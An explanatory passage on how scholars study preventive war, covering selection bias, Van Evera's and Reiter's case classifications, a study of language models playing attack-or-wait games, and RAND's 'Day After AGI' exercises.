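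Studying only the cases that ended in war can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there were 200 shifts in power, 10 of which led to war, and leaders argued that it was "now or never" in nine of the wars and 95 of the peaceful cases. The argument appears in 90 per cent of the wars, but war broke out in only nine of the 104 cases where leaders made it, or about 9 per cent. The argument could still matter a great deal, since war broke out in only about 1 per cent of the cases where nobody made it. To measure its effect, a historian needs both the wars and the peaceful cases.

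The early 1930s show why peaceful cases are hard to interpret. Britain and France together spent about six times as much on defence as Germany in 1930 and twice as much in 1933, but Germany overtook them in 1935. They did not attack while they were ahead, and Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, later said that France should have. Van Evera argues that Hitler's peaceful declarations helped to prevent an attack by hiding his aims. This is plausible and agrees with the models in which a rising state conceals its growth. But few cases could count against the theory if the absence of an attack is taken as evidence that the rival hid its intentions well.

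Motives are also hard to establish because a leader who wants war for other reasons can claim that waiting would be fatal. In August 1939, Hitler told his generals that Germany had to strike or face certain destruction sooner or later. Van Evera treats this as evidence that windows influenced him, but also notes that Hitler relied on such arguments to win over sceptical generals. Leaders are therefore not always more candid in private than in public, since they also need to persuade the people they meet with privately.

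Scholars can classify the same wars differently. Van Evera reports that Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars among 67 since 1815, namely the First World War, China's war with the United States in Korea and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Van Evera leaves out the Korean case and adds Hitler's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries in 1940 and probably the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. They agree on only two wars, and they disagree about which actions made the First World War pre-emptive. With so few events, reclassifying a handful can change a statistical result.

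### What simulations add

In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same situation many times and record peace as well as war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four language models play 320 games, each between copies of a single model. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing. Peace was the next best outcome, followed by mutual attack, and the worst was doing nothing while someone else attacked.

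| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, who did not know how long the game would last | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players, told that there would be ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players who could exchange public messages | 43% | 33 of 34 |

In the basic version, the models almost always attacked immediately or not at all. This provides little evidence about preventive war because neither player's strength ever changed, so a player with a reason to attack in the third round would normally have had the same reason in the first. A test of preventive timing would have to make one player weaker over time and tell that player in advance.

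Behaviour also varied between models. OpenAI's GPT-5 went to war in 96 per cent of its games and Anthropic's Sonnet in 33 per cent. Sonnet never went to war in the basic game, but always did when it knew there would be ten rounds. When the models knew the number of rounds, they often reasoned backwards from the last one, as game theory textbooks do, so they may have been reproducing the theory rather than providing independent evidence for it. Chupilkin warns against treating the results as evidence of how real states behave, and presents the games as a way to probe mechanisms and generate hypotheses.

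Exercises with people come closer to how governments decide. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises that all used the same scenario. Participants discussed a fictional crisis under a simulated national security adviser. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response.

This is consistent with Van Evera's view that beliefs about power matter as much as power itself, but the exercises cannot establish whether the belief came before the preference for aggressive policies. Participants who already favoured those policies may have been more willing to believe in such an advantage. They also knew that nobody would retaliate. An exercise could separate the effect of belief from that of temperament by randomly assigning different forecasts of the rival's progress to similar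 groups and comparing their recommendations.
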